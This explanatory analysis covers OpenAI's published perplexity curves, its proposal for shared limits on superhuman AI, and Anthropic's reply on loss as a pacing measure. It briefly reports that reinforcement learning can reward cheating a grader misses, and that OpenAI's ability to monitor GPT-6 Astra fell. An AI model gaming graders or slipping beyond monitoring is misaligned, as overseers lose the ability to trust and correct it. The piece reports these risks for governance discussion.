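OpenAI published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

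This does not mean that OpenAI was improving its models seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the measure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture, so the old rate was a misleadingly low baseline for the comparison. Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape might be a result of how the measurement was done. Mowshowitz doubted that, but OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small.

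The data still showed that OpenAI had an internal model that predicted text better than GPT-6.2, its newest public model, which release dates could not have revealed. Pachocki accepted that publishing the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman built on Pachocki's idea by calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason for limiting even well-aligned systems: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

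That position is more demanding than Altman's in September, when he agreed to pace the frontier without saying how. He and Brockman also proposed that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. By that standard OpenAI might already be close to a limit, because it had reported that its ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra had fallen substantially. But Constantin notes that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company did not.

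Even companies that wanted to agree on a limit would find it hard to set the number. When OpenAI published its graph, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which perplexity. A limit might come just before a dangerous ability appears or long after.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he saw several drawbacks in using it as a limit.

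Pretraining loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit based only on perplexity, which is calculated from loss, would have treated the two models the same.

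The perplexity measure is also easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If a model has a perplexity of 4 and 1% of the words in the test contain a Z, training it to give each of those words a probability of one in a million would raise its perplexity to about 4.5. The model could still do nearly everything, but it would appear to be much further from the limit. An embedded evaluator who could inspect the training data might catch a trick this crude, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

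Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious worry after July, because such training can reward cheating that the grader misses. According to Lorica, Anthropic also raised the problem that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because models read text in fragments and developers divide it differently. If one model treats "sunflower" as a single fragment and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If another splits it into "sun" and "flower" and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although both models gave the whole word the same chance. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but OpenAI and Anthropic also tested their models on different data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's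 Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan would compare only the shapes of the two curves, not their heights.

These objections rule out perplexity as the only measure, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". He had himself noted that companies are hard to compare and that perplexity leaves out later training. Larsen and colleagues thought a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing, and would accept it as one part of a larger set of rules. That seems the right use for it, particularly now that pretraining is improving quickly again.

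Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Even that would require the companies to decide whose current model sets the limit. If it were GPT-6.2, OpenAI would have to put aside a stronger model it had already trained. If it were OpenAI's internal model, OpenAI could keep using it while competitors could still catch up, and the limit would slow only the company already ahead.
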